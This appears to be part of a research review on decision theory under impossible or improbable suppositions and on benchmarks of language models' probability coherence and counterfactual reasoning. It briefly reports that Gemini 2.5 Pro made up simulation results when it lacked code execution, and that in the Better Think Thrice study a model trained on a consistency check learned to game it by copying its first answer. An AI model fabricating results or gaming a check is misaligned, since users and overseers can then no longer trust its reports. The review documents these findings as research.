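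Unlike exploration, this approach can handle infinitely long plans. If an agent chooses between two actions at random every day, any particular infinite plan has probability zero, so the agent can't condition on it in the usual way. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses these plans and avoids the problem by conditioning on actions only up to a fixed final step. With a Popper function, the agent could condition on the whole plan.

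But the axioms don't determine these values, just as they didn't determine the robot's beliefs about an empty drawer. An agent that is certain to take the $5 could have a valid Popper function on which taking the $10 yields nothing, so it would keep taking the $5. The approach solves Pruss's problem only because we supply the probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 ourselves, from what we know about loaded coins. It also changes nothing in the cosmic ray case, because going right has a positive probability there, and a Popper function must then agree with the ratio formula.

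### Supposing the action without its usual causes

Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT 2*, calls the problem of conditioning on the impossible an important argument for causal decision theory, the main rival to evidential theory. A causal agent considers what would happen if it took each action, holding fixed whatever the action does not affect. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent supposes an intervention that makes it take the $10 and correctly predicts that it would get $10. In the cosmic ray case, an intervention that sends the agent right is no evidence of damage, so the probability of a malfunction stays at one in a million. The right path is then worth about 9.999, and the agent takes it.

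In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski discusses an argument that causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) should agree. Demski thinks its most doubtful assumption is that when an agent randomises, the probabilities it chooses fully control what it does. The cosmic ray case violates this assumption because a malfunction can also determine the action.

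Causal theory gets these cases right by supposing something that may be impossible. Pruss illustrates the difficulty with a one-cent bonus for agents that can't act irrationally. If the agent has this property by nature, it gets the bonus whatever it does, so loading the coin is worth $2.01. But loading the coin would show that the agent lacks the property, and would then be worth only $2.00. Treating the act as an intervention doesn't settle which of these facts to hold fixed.

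The choice between the causal and evidential rules can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent believes that the past determines everything it does, and must accept one of two bets on the proposition that the past determined it to take the second bet. The first bet wins 10 if the proposition is true and loses 1 if it is false, while the second wins 1 or loses 10. The causal rule holds the past fixed, so it favors the first bet, which is better by 9 whether or not the proposition is true. But if the agent takes the first bet, the proposition is false and it loses 1, whereas if it takes the second, it wins 1, so the evidential rule favors the second. In response to similar examples from Arif Ahmed, Kment proposes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that the agent should use the evidential rule on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its action, and the causal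 rule otherwise.

An agent that faces copies of itself has a similar problem. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical programs that each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Under causal decision theory, the other program has some fixed probability p of cooperating, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both programs therefore defect and get 1, although they are identical and could never have made different choices from each other. Many decision theorists accept that defecting is rational here, but Soares and Fallenstein consider it a mistake.

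Causal reasoning can go wrong when a choice matters only in a very unlikely case. In a puzzle from Wolfgang Schwarz, three pilots with the same goals and information vote on whether to continue to their destination or divert to a service station for medical treatment. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would mean that a cosmic ray had hit one of them. Causal decision theory therefore appears to favor voting to divert, so the ship always diverts, although almost nobody needs treatment. Pilots who follow evidential decision theory treat their own votes as evidence of how the others will vote, and they vote to continue.

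Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, blame causal decision theory's failures on "impossible interventions". Their alternative supposes that the agent's decision procedure gives a certain output wherever it runs, so the choices of identical programs change together. But if the procedure is deterministic, its output is a mathematical fact, and to suppose a different output is to suppose something mathematically false. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning can't handle such suppositions.

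## How language models rate and combine improbable events

The household robot example specified the robot's probabilities. With a language model, someone first has to estimate them, and different methods can give different estimates for the same improbable event.

### The probability of a sentence and the probability of an event

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability it gives a sentence is the product of the probabilities it gives the sentence's tokens. This measures how likely the model is to produce that exact sentence, which has little to do with whether the sentence is true. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) describes an artificial language built from web text. In that language, the ordinary question "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about 3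 in 100 million.

We can also ask a model how likely an event is, and it will write a number such as 0.02. This stated probability is about the event, but it can change with the wording of the question, and its precision is limited by how many decimal places the model writes.

The two measures are only weakly related. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) obtained both from four models for everyday suppositions and outcomes, and found correlations between 0.08 and 0.16. One reason is that sentence probability also depends on length, grammar, word frequency and topic. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences about craving a glass of "cold water", "water cold" and "cold laptops". Across eight models, absurd sentences like the one about laptops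 were less probable than ungrammatical ones like "water cold".

Sentence probabilities are most useful for comparing sentences that differ in a single word, and they can register extremely small differences. But they don't have to obey the laws of probability for events. A burglar stealing the key can't be more likely than someone stealing it, yet "a burglar stole the key" may well be a more common sentence than "someone or other stole the key". Tests of coherence therefore need stated probabilities, or some other estimate of what the model represents as true.

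### Rare sentences

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, which makes it hard to check a model's estimates. LeBrun and colleagues avoided this problem by training GPT-2, an early language model, on 1.5 million sentences and treating its output as the language to learn. They trained other networks on a million sentences of this output, then compared the networks' probabilities for 500,000 new sentences with the true ones from GPT-2.

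The networks gave the new sentences too little probability. Some underestimation was inevitable, because the average shortfall in log probability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. But the underestimation was worse for rarer sentences. The missing probability went to ill-formed sequences, which the researchers made by corrupting real sentences, rather than to common sentences.

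After about five passes through the training data, one network gave nearly the right probability to every sentence it had trained on, including the rare ones, but it still underestimated the probability of new sentences. Training on more data reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. These networks were tiny by current standards, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to the size of errors in models used now. Still, the pattern is what we would expect, because training only weakly penalises errors in rare contexts.

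### Impossible events and unlikely ones

A model that reasons from a strange premise has to distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* with sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "guest" makes the event unlikely but possible. Replacing "doctor" with "medication" or "stamp" makes it impossible, though only "medication" fits the topic.

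Models generally gave the sentence about the doctor a higher probability than the impossible ones. But when the unlikely sentence had an off-topic word, like "guest", and the impossible one had an on-topic word, like "medication", every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, in both English and Mandarin. Larger models did no better. None of ten Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, performed above chance at any stage of training.

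This is a concern for improbable premises because they often rule out the typical continuation. As long as "doctor" is an option, the model will probably choose it, and its poor ranking of "guest" and "medication" does no harm. If the premise is that no doctor was involved, the model's choice depends on that ranking.

The experiment covers only one kind of impossibility, in which an inanimate object does something that requires a mind. It tested open models from 2025 or earlier that had not been trained to follow instructions. A model could also predict the word even if it correctly represents that medication cannot discover anything, because writers make slips and use figures of speech.

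In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked inside language models for knowledge of how probable or possible an event is. They used sets of sentences about, for example, chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activity at the final full stop. The average is a direction along which, for example, improbable sentences differ from impossible ones, and they used it to classify new sentences.

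In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified sentences as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. This was also true for sentences from the collection Michaelov and colleagues had used, including ones with a misleading on-topic word. Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The table shows some of their results for Gemma-2-9B.

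| Someone is about to... | People who called it possible | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

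The network's internal activity therefore distinguishes five days without sleep from five years, even though the sentence probabilities barely do. This is somewhat like the taxi network, which had learned an accurate map but still proposed illegal turns. The researchers fitted their predictions to people's answers, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. However, they report preliminary evidence that altering the activity along these directions changes what the model writes. The categories are also broad, so a model could separate the improbable from the impossible without distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-a-billion one.

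### Whether stated probabilities agree with one another

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's answers. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next return was to fall within various ranges, using a separate chat for each question.

In one set of answers, the probabilities were 0.4000 for a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 for a rise of up to one standard deviation, and 0.8167 for a move within either range. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. A trader who buys tickets on the first two and sells a ticket on the third makes 0.033 whatever the stock does, or 0.011 per unit staked.

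The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make GPT-OSS-120B's answers about ten times as incoherent.

Asking each question in a separate chat probably accounts for much of this incoherence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating exceeding various thresholds. For almost every combination of model and probability law, answers given in separate chats violated the law in more than half of the scenarios. When the models could see their earlier answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's violations fell to 10 percent and Gemma-4-31B's to one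 scenario in 30. More consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate, since a model can fit its later answers to a bad first one.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, set a harder test, which requires a model to infer something that the prompt does not state. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Their track records imply a probability of 0.258 that one source, the Gazette, is careful. The plant's probability of closing is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the overall probability of closure is

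0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate chat and compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the one implied by its other answers. The gap is measured in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For probabilities near 50 percent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent gap is an estimate of the gap that remains after accounting for random variation between wordings of the same question. It is averaged differently from the mean gap, so it can be larger.

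| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The two best models' direct answers were within 2 percentage points of the implied answers on average. GLM and Gemini had the same mean gap, but much of GLM's gap came from changes in the question's wording, so asking in several wordings and averaging the answers should reduce it. Averaging would help Gemini less, because its direct answers differed from the implied ones in a similar way however Potash phrased the question. The estimates of the gaps that persist across wordings come from only 83 cases, and for Opus, Grok and GLM those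 gaps could be zero.

Every model was almost perfectly coherent on the simplest items, where the prompt gave all the numbers, but questions about improbable premises are rarely that simple. The large gaps appeared mainly when a claim had several linked parts, especially if the prompt described the evidence only in words such as "usually".

Within each model, answers that disagreed more with each other tended to be further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Disagreement could therefore be a useful sign of error for rare premises, because one can check it without waiting for the premise to come true.

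Potash also tested interventions, and the models got nearly all of these right. The only errors were on one item about batteries. When asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if slow charging were imposed on it, DeepSeek answered 0.6735, but the correct answer was 0.605. DeepSeek's figure was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from a better production line. It had conditioned on slow charging when the question called for a subjunctive supposition. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

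### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models follow Bayes' rule as evidence accumulates. In one task, a model played Twenty Questions about animals, and the researchers checked its beliefs against its own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. In another, it had to identify one of eight invented protein classes from a series of experiments. The prompt specified how likely each class was to produce each result.

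Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models departed substantially from Bayes' rule within a few observations. By the end, they assigned the correct answer a probability that was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did when it chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it were nearly exact on the simpler protein task, and one stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

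A harder version of the protein task has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but made up the results when it couldn't run code. With Python, it wrote a proper simulation and performed nearly as well as the ideal agent.

Potash, by contrast, found no link between coherence and the amount of reasoning. The two results are compatible, because Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while all of Potash's models reasoned to some extent. Reasoning seems to help a model carry out a calculation it has already set up. In the protein task, the prompt supplied every likelihood, so the model never had to decide what an unfamiliar situation would be evidence of, which is usually the hardest part of reasoning from a rare premise.

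### Conditional statements

If confidence in "if A, then B" should equal the probability of B given A, a model's ratings of conditionals should match its conditional probabilities. Orth and colleagues tested whether they match, using 144 conditionals about everyday situations. They asked two Llama and two Qwen models how probable B was supposing A, how probable the statement "if A, then B" was, and how acceptable that statement sounded.

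In all four models, ratings of the conditional "if A, then B" rose with the probability of B given A, but less than one for one. The ratings also depended on whether A was relevant to B. For example, "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd even if the TV almost certainly works. People's judgements also depend on relevance, and more consistently than the models' ratings did. The larger models were not reliably closer to human judgements.

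Half of these conditionals start from a premise that is improbable by everyday standards. They could therefore be used to test whether a model interprets "if" as logic textbooks define it, which would make almost any conditional with an improbable premise acceptable. The main analysis does not test this because it pools them with the other conditionals.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimated conditional probabilities from a model's internal activity instead of asking the model for them. They trained classifiers to judge from this activity whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither, and applied the same method to statements of the form "Given x, P". They count a belief P as stable to the extent that it survives conditioning on the other statements x that the model doesn't disbelieve.

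Across 12 models, at most 0.21 percent of the measured pairs were exactly coherent, but most were close. In the three subject areas tested, the typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062 per probability. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable of two equally probable beliefs tended to shift more when a user challenged it, although most of the individual differences were inconclusive.

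This measure deliberately excludes statements that the model rates as false, which include most extremely improbable premises. Adding them would not work, because in the logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false, much as a conditional bet is refunded when its condition fails. If x is almost certainly false, a coherent model must put nearly all its probability on "neither", whatever probability it assigns to P given x. Recovering that conditional probability requires dividing by the small probability that remains, which magnifies any error in the classifier.

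### Why rare conditions escape these tests

Few of the events in these experiments are very rare. If stock returns were normal and independent, the least likely combinations that Andrews and Sarkar asked about, such as a large fall on each of two days, would have a probability of about 2.5 percent. They told the models to give four decimal places, so a model could write "one in a million" only as zero. Potash kept only items in which the main event and the unstated facts had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and treated any answer below 0.01 as 0.01. *Latent Coherence* therefore doesn't measure coherence under very rare conditions.

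Potash's filter was reasonable. Suppose the Gazette had only a one-in-a-million chance of being careful. Changing the probability that the plant closes if the Gazette is careful would then change the total probability of closure by at most a millionth, so a model could give an absurd answer about this rare case and still pass.

The profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's inconsistent probabilities is also a poor measure of its errors about improbable events. Suppose a model gives "the drawer is empty" a probability of 0.0000001 but gives "the drawer is empty and the key was stolen" 0.000001. The second event can't be more probable than the first, and dividing the second probability by the first gives theft a probability of 10 if the drawer is empty, though no probability can exceed 1. But the trader's guaranteed profit would be less than a millionth per unit staked.

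Ordinary accuracy scores can also miss problems with improbable outcomes. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but have a small chance of abruptly changing course, as happens in finance and epidemics. More capable models gave worse forecasts, mainly because they raised the upper end of their predictions to follow the growth. When the researchers scored the same forecasts only on whether the quantity would pass a conventional threshold, the more capable models scored better.

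*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with much smaller probabilities. It estimates how often a model will write something harmful when such outputs occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion attempts. It does not estimate what the model would expect if something that rare were true.

A coherence test for rare premises could include the premise in every question. In the pump example, we could ask a model to suppose that all three backup pumps have failed, then ask for four probabilities: that the pumps share a weakness, that the emergency generator will start if they share one, that it will start if they don't, and that it will start overall. If the first three answers are 0.999, 0.5 and 0.99, the fourth should be about 0.50. A model that answers 0.99 because it fails to account for what the failure implies about the pumps would have a gap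 of 4.6 in log-odds, more than ten times the largest average in Potash's table. The calculation doesn't use the probability of the failure itself, so that probability can be as small as we like. The four questions should go to separate chats, since a model with its earlier answers in context may adjust the last one to fit them.

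## How language models reason from suppositions that contradict what they know

When we ask a language model to suppose that all three backup pumps have failed, it can reason from that premise without deciding whether to believe it, as it would have to if someone asserted the failure as fact. It has to deduce what follows directly, such as that no water is moving, and keep the knowledge that the premise leaves intact, such as how heat flows through a plant. It may also have to trace the consequences through many steps, from the rising temperature to what the operators do an hour later. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

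Most of the tests use knowledge conflicts, in which the premise contradicts something the model learned in training. They grew out of the idea of changing an assumption behind a task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) did this to 11 tasks that models did well. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, which has no digit 9. GPT-4 and three other models of the time did much worse under the changed assumptions, which suggests that they relied partly on procedures that worked only in the usual case.

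### Judging arguments by their logic

In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can judge what follows from statements they know to be false. They built CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 problems, from ten chains of categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. The chains provide true statements ("all cats are felines") and false ones ("some cats are not felines"), which they combined into nine forms of argument. Half of the arguments are valid. In the other half, an unrelated statement replaces part of the conclusion, so it no longer follows. The researchers also balanced problems that agree with the facts against problems that conflict with them. GPT-4o then rewrote the arguments as everyday questions, so that models couldn't rely on recognising a familiar logical formula.

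One problem has two premises: if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes; and some aircraft are not planes. The question is whether there are any cars that aren't vehicles. The correct answer is yes, since otherwise all aircraft would be planes. A second problem swaps "cars" and "vehicles", and the correct answer is still yes. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters repeatedly answered no to the first problem and yes to the second. Both of its answers are true in the real world, but only the second follows from the premises.

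Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on CounterLogic and five other datasets. They told the models to ignore whether the premises were true. When the conclusion followed from the premises, the models were right 72 percent of the time if it agreed with the facts and 58 percent if it didn't.

This 14-point difference averages very different results. The gap was 27 points on a set of syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises, but only about 4 points on CounterLogic. Within CounterLogic, the largest gap was 32 points, for arguments of the form "p or q; not p; therefore q". Adding steps to the arguments did not widen the gap. The other four datasets had no labels showing which conclusions were true, so the researchers used models' own judgements, and in some of these datasets conflicting cases greatly outnumbered the rest. The results for the syllogisms and CounterLogic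 are therefore easier to interpret.

On those two datasets, the models trained to reason at length before answering had little trouble. OpenAI's o3-mini had no gap on the syllogisms and a gap of 2 points on CounterLogic, and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had gaps of 1 and 4 points. Leading models now generally reason this way, so the 14-point average probably overstates the problem for simple deductions.

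The researchers also found a way to reduce the gap, which they call Flag & Reason. They first asked the model whether the conclusion was factually correct, then gave it the whole argument in the same conversation. This halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. GPT-4o's accuracy on the syllogisms rose from 87 percent to nearly 100. Putting both questions into a single prompt did not help. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the two-step version lowered accuracy on the syllogisms from 96 to 84 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *If Pigs Could Fly… Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?* (Balappanawar, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2025), reported an average gap of 27 points without Flag & Reason and 11 with it.

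### Belief bias

People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. They tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion and reject valid ones when they don't. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) looks for the cause of this bias inside ten Qwen and Gemma models, using 1,280 syllogisms. One valid example with a false conclusion is "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats". An invalid one with a true conclusion is "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines".

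The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged the arguments correctly.

| Argument | Conclusion | Answering immediately | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 99% |
| Valid | False | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | True | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid | False | 98% | 100% |

The researchers then looked for directions in the model's internal activity, much as Lepori and colleagues did for improbable and impossible events. They found one direction that separates arguments the model classifies as valid from those it classifies as invalid, and another that separates statements it classifies as true from those it classifies as false.

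In the two models the researchers examined most closely, the directions for validity and truth were quite similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The similarity between validity and each of two control concepts stayed within 0.17 of zero. Adding the truth direction to the model's activity while it judged an argument could change its verdict from invalid to valid. Across models and prompts, the bias was stronger when the two directions were more similar.

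Bertolazzi and colleagues then reduced the bias by shifting the model's activity away from the pattern it had when judging truth. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average advantage when truth and validity agreed fell from 35 points to 7, with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the overlap helps cause the bias. The overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because step-by-step reasoning also removed most of the bias but left the two directions about as similar as before.

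The researchers suspect that models confuse truth with validity because the valid arguments in their training data mostly have true premises. If so, the models have learned a shortcut that usually works. A valid argument from true premises can't have a false conclusion, so when the premises are true, a false conclusion shows that the argument is invalid. The shortcut fails only when a premise is false, as a supposition that contradicts the facts always is.

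The wording of a premise also affects whether models follow it. In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, players change the rules by moving words around, so the rule "wall is you" puts the player in control of the walls. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities models gave to moves that obeyed such rules with those they gave to moves that fitted the words' usual associations. When the rules were in plain English, Llama-3-70B favoured the usual associations by 0.18, a stronger bias than the much smaller Llama-3-8B showed. When the same rules were written as code, Llama-3-70B favoured the correct moves by 0.29.

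Code presumably helps because it weakens the associations that words carry. That works in a game that displays all its rules. But working out the consequences of most suppositions requires unstated knowledge, and a method that suppresses everything a model associates with a word such as "wall" would suppress the useful knowledge too.

### Keeping what the premise leaves intact

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, a model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France but keep its knowledge that the tower is in Paris. They call such questions multi-hop because answering them means combining at least two facts, in this case one from the premise and one from the model's memory.

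Their main experiment used causes and effects. Here is one complete item:

- Premise: assume that excessive rain causes deserts to expand.
- Question: given this, does excessive rain cause cacti to grow?
- Expected answer: yes, because the model should already know that cacti grow in deserts.

The researchers put questions of this form to GPT-4o, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and to the reasoning version of GPT-5. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

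| The premise... | Example of a premise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| repeats something the model knows | Rain causes flooding | 90–100% |
| adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | 60–75% |
| contradicts something the model knows | Rain makes deserts expand | about 50% |
| is irrelevant to the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | high, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Yamin and colleagues point out that the new information is slightly odd, since rain doesn't normally affect what children eat. They therefore see it as a weaker contradiction, which would explain why its results fall between those for familiar and contradictory premises.

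GPT-5 did no better than chance on contradictory premises, which is surprising because weaker reasoning models handled false syllogisms well. This may be partly because of the questions. For example, even if rain made deserts expand, too much rain would still be bad for a cactus for the ordinary reasons. A model that answers no may therefore have ignored the premise, or it may have accepted the premise and also used relevant background knowledge.

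The question about Paris can also be read in two ways. If we conditioned on learning that Paris is in Italy, we would conclude that the Eiffel Tower is in Italy too. If we instead made the subjunctive supposition that Paris had always been in Italy, the tower might not exist, since Gustave Eiffel's company built it for a French world's fair. The question's grammar suggests the subjunctive reading, but the expected answer comes from conditioning. Which facts still hold under a premise depends on the kind of supposition, and a short question often doesn't make clear which kind is meant.

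### What fine-tuning damaged

Yamin and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o to reason from suppositions by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on 160 worked examples. Its accuracy rose to about 90 percent when the premise added something new, but hardly improved when the premise contradicted what it had learned in its original training. Fine-tuning also improved GPT-4o's accuracy on questions with an irrelevant premise, but reduced that of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

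Companies also train their models to stay close to the facts, which could explain some of these results. To exclude this possibility, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world of entities and relations. In this world, every question has a definite answer. The networks first learned the individual facts and how to combine two of them. The researchers then fine-tuned them on equal numbers of three types of question:

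- The premise replaces the first fact. An everyday equivalent is "If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?"
- The premise replaces the second fact, as in the question about Paris, Italy and the Eiffel Tower.
- The premise is irrelevant, as in "If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?"

The networks soon learned to repeat whatever new entity the premise mentioned. This gives the right answer when the premise replaces the second fact, so accuracy on those questions rose quickly, though it later fell. Accuracy stayed low throughout on questions with an irrelevant premise, where repeating the new entity is like answering "Canada" to the question about New York. The networks had not learned when to ignore the premise, and they stopped giving answers that they could have worked out before fine-tuning.

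Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the same kind of network to write out the intermediate steps for ordinary questions, it reached 100 percent accuracy. When they included hypothetical questions in the original training, accuracy approached 100 percent even on the type of question that was hardest for the network. Labelling the hypothetical questions with a special marker sped up learning.

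These results suggest that transformers can learn to combine a false premise with true background knowledge, but that this ability is hard to add afterwards with a few examples. But the invented world was very simple. Each premise changed one fact and each question combined two facts, whereas a supposition about the real world can affect thousands of things to different degrees.

### Tracing consequences over many steps

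*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 questions like "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" from places such as the *xkcd* "What If?" site and the AlternateHistory forum. Such questions have no single correct answer, but some answers are clearly better than others. Of the 220 questions, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 combine the two.

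GPT-5.4 graded the answers in two ways. For the process score, it broke each answer into claims, identified the causal links between them and calculated the share of links that the answer explicitly supported. For the rubric score, it graded each answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, including whether the answer stayed faithful to the premise, covered the main mechanisms and dealt properly with uncertainty. The overall score is the average of the two, on a scale of 0 to 100.

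| Model | Process: science | Process: society | Rubric: science | Rubric: society | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.4 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 43.2 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 52.0 |

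The overall scores include the mixed questions. Four smaller models scored between 41 and 44, so more capable models do better, and newer models may score higher.

All six models had higher process scores on scientific questions than on social ones, by between 8 and 16 points. Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that physical systems follow stable laws, whereas history depends on institutions and on many people reacting to one another. This is plausible, but the gap was only 2 to 5 points on the rubric score. The process-score gap also disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a prompt designed for causal reasoning. Its score fell from 73 to 64 on scientific questions and rose from 57 to 68 on social ones. At least some of the original gap therefore seems to come from how the model writes its answers rather than from what it knows about science and society.

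Wang and colleagues also examined the answers that scored below 60 overall. For every model, the most common fault was a missing or unsupported causal link, which affected 49 to 70 percent of these answers. Drifting from the premise was less common, affecting 15 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30 to 39 percent of the other models'.

The same six models answered between 90 and 93 percent of questions correctly on IfQA, an older test that asks short factual questions under a false supposition. They can therefore usually accept such a premise and work out one consequence. They have more difficulty choosing which consequences matter and explaining how each leads to the next.

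### Scoring answers that nobody can check

The grades in *The Illusion of What If* are fairly reproducible. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the grader, the six models ranked in the same order and their scores changed by an average of 0.6 points. The correlation between the automatic grades and people's grades was 0.83, compared with 0.94 between different people's grades.

But none of these graders can compare an answer with what would have happened in a world without smartphones. The process score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, and Wang and colleagues say it does not establish whether the links are true. An answer might claim that without smartphones, people would have talked more on trains, made more friends and therefore voted in greater numbers. If it explains each step, it can earn a perfect process score even if none of this would have happened.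 The rubric may catch such errors, but it depends on what its writers considered plausible.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a model's reasoning without knowing the correct answers. The model answers a question, changes one of its assumptions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The third answer should match the first. For example, if the number of apples in a sum changes from five to eight and back to five, the model should return to its original answer.

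A mismatch shows that something has gone wrong, but a match doesn't show that the model's answer under the supposition is accurate. Coherence scores have the same limit. A model will pass the check if it ignores both changes, or if it makes a mistake in the middle step and then returns to its original answer. It can also pass by copying its first answer, because it usually works through all three steps in one response. Lin and colleagues found that a model could learn to do this if they rewarded it for matching answers, and they stopped the training early to prevent it.

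Some questions about a supposition have no correct answer unless we say more about what we are supposing. Lin and colleagues give the example of supposing that 6 is a prime number and asking whether it is divisible by 2. The answer is no if we keep the definition of a prime number, and yes if we keep the fact that 6 is 2 times 3. The premise contradicts the two together, so we have to give up one of them, and the question doesn't specify which.

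### False premises and improbable ones

None of these experiments measured the probability that the models assigned to the premises. Many of the false statements in CounterLogic, such as "some cats are not felines", are false by definition, like the claim that 6 is prime. The failure of three pumps, by contrast, is extremely unlikely but contradicts nothing that a model has learned about pumps. Doing a sum in base 9 is not improbable at all, and Wu and colleagues stress that they were not looking for assumptions outside human experience.

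Deduction also avoids the main difficulty with rare premises. If B guarantees A, the probability of A given B is 1, whether the probability of B is one in two or one in a million. The difficulty arises when B leaves A uncertain and the model has little evidence about what usually happens when B is true. A model could therefore judge every argument in CounterLogic correctly and still be badly wrong about whether the emergency generator will start.

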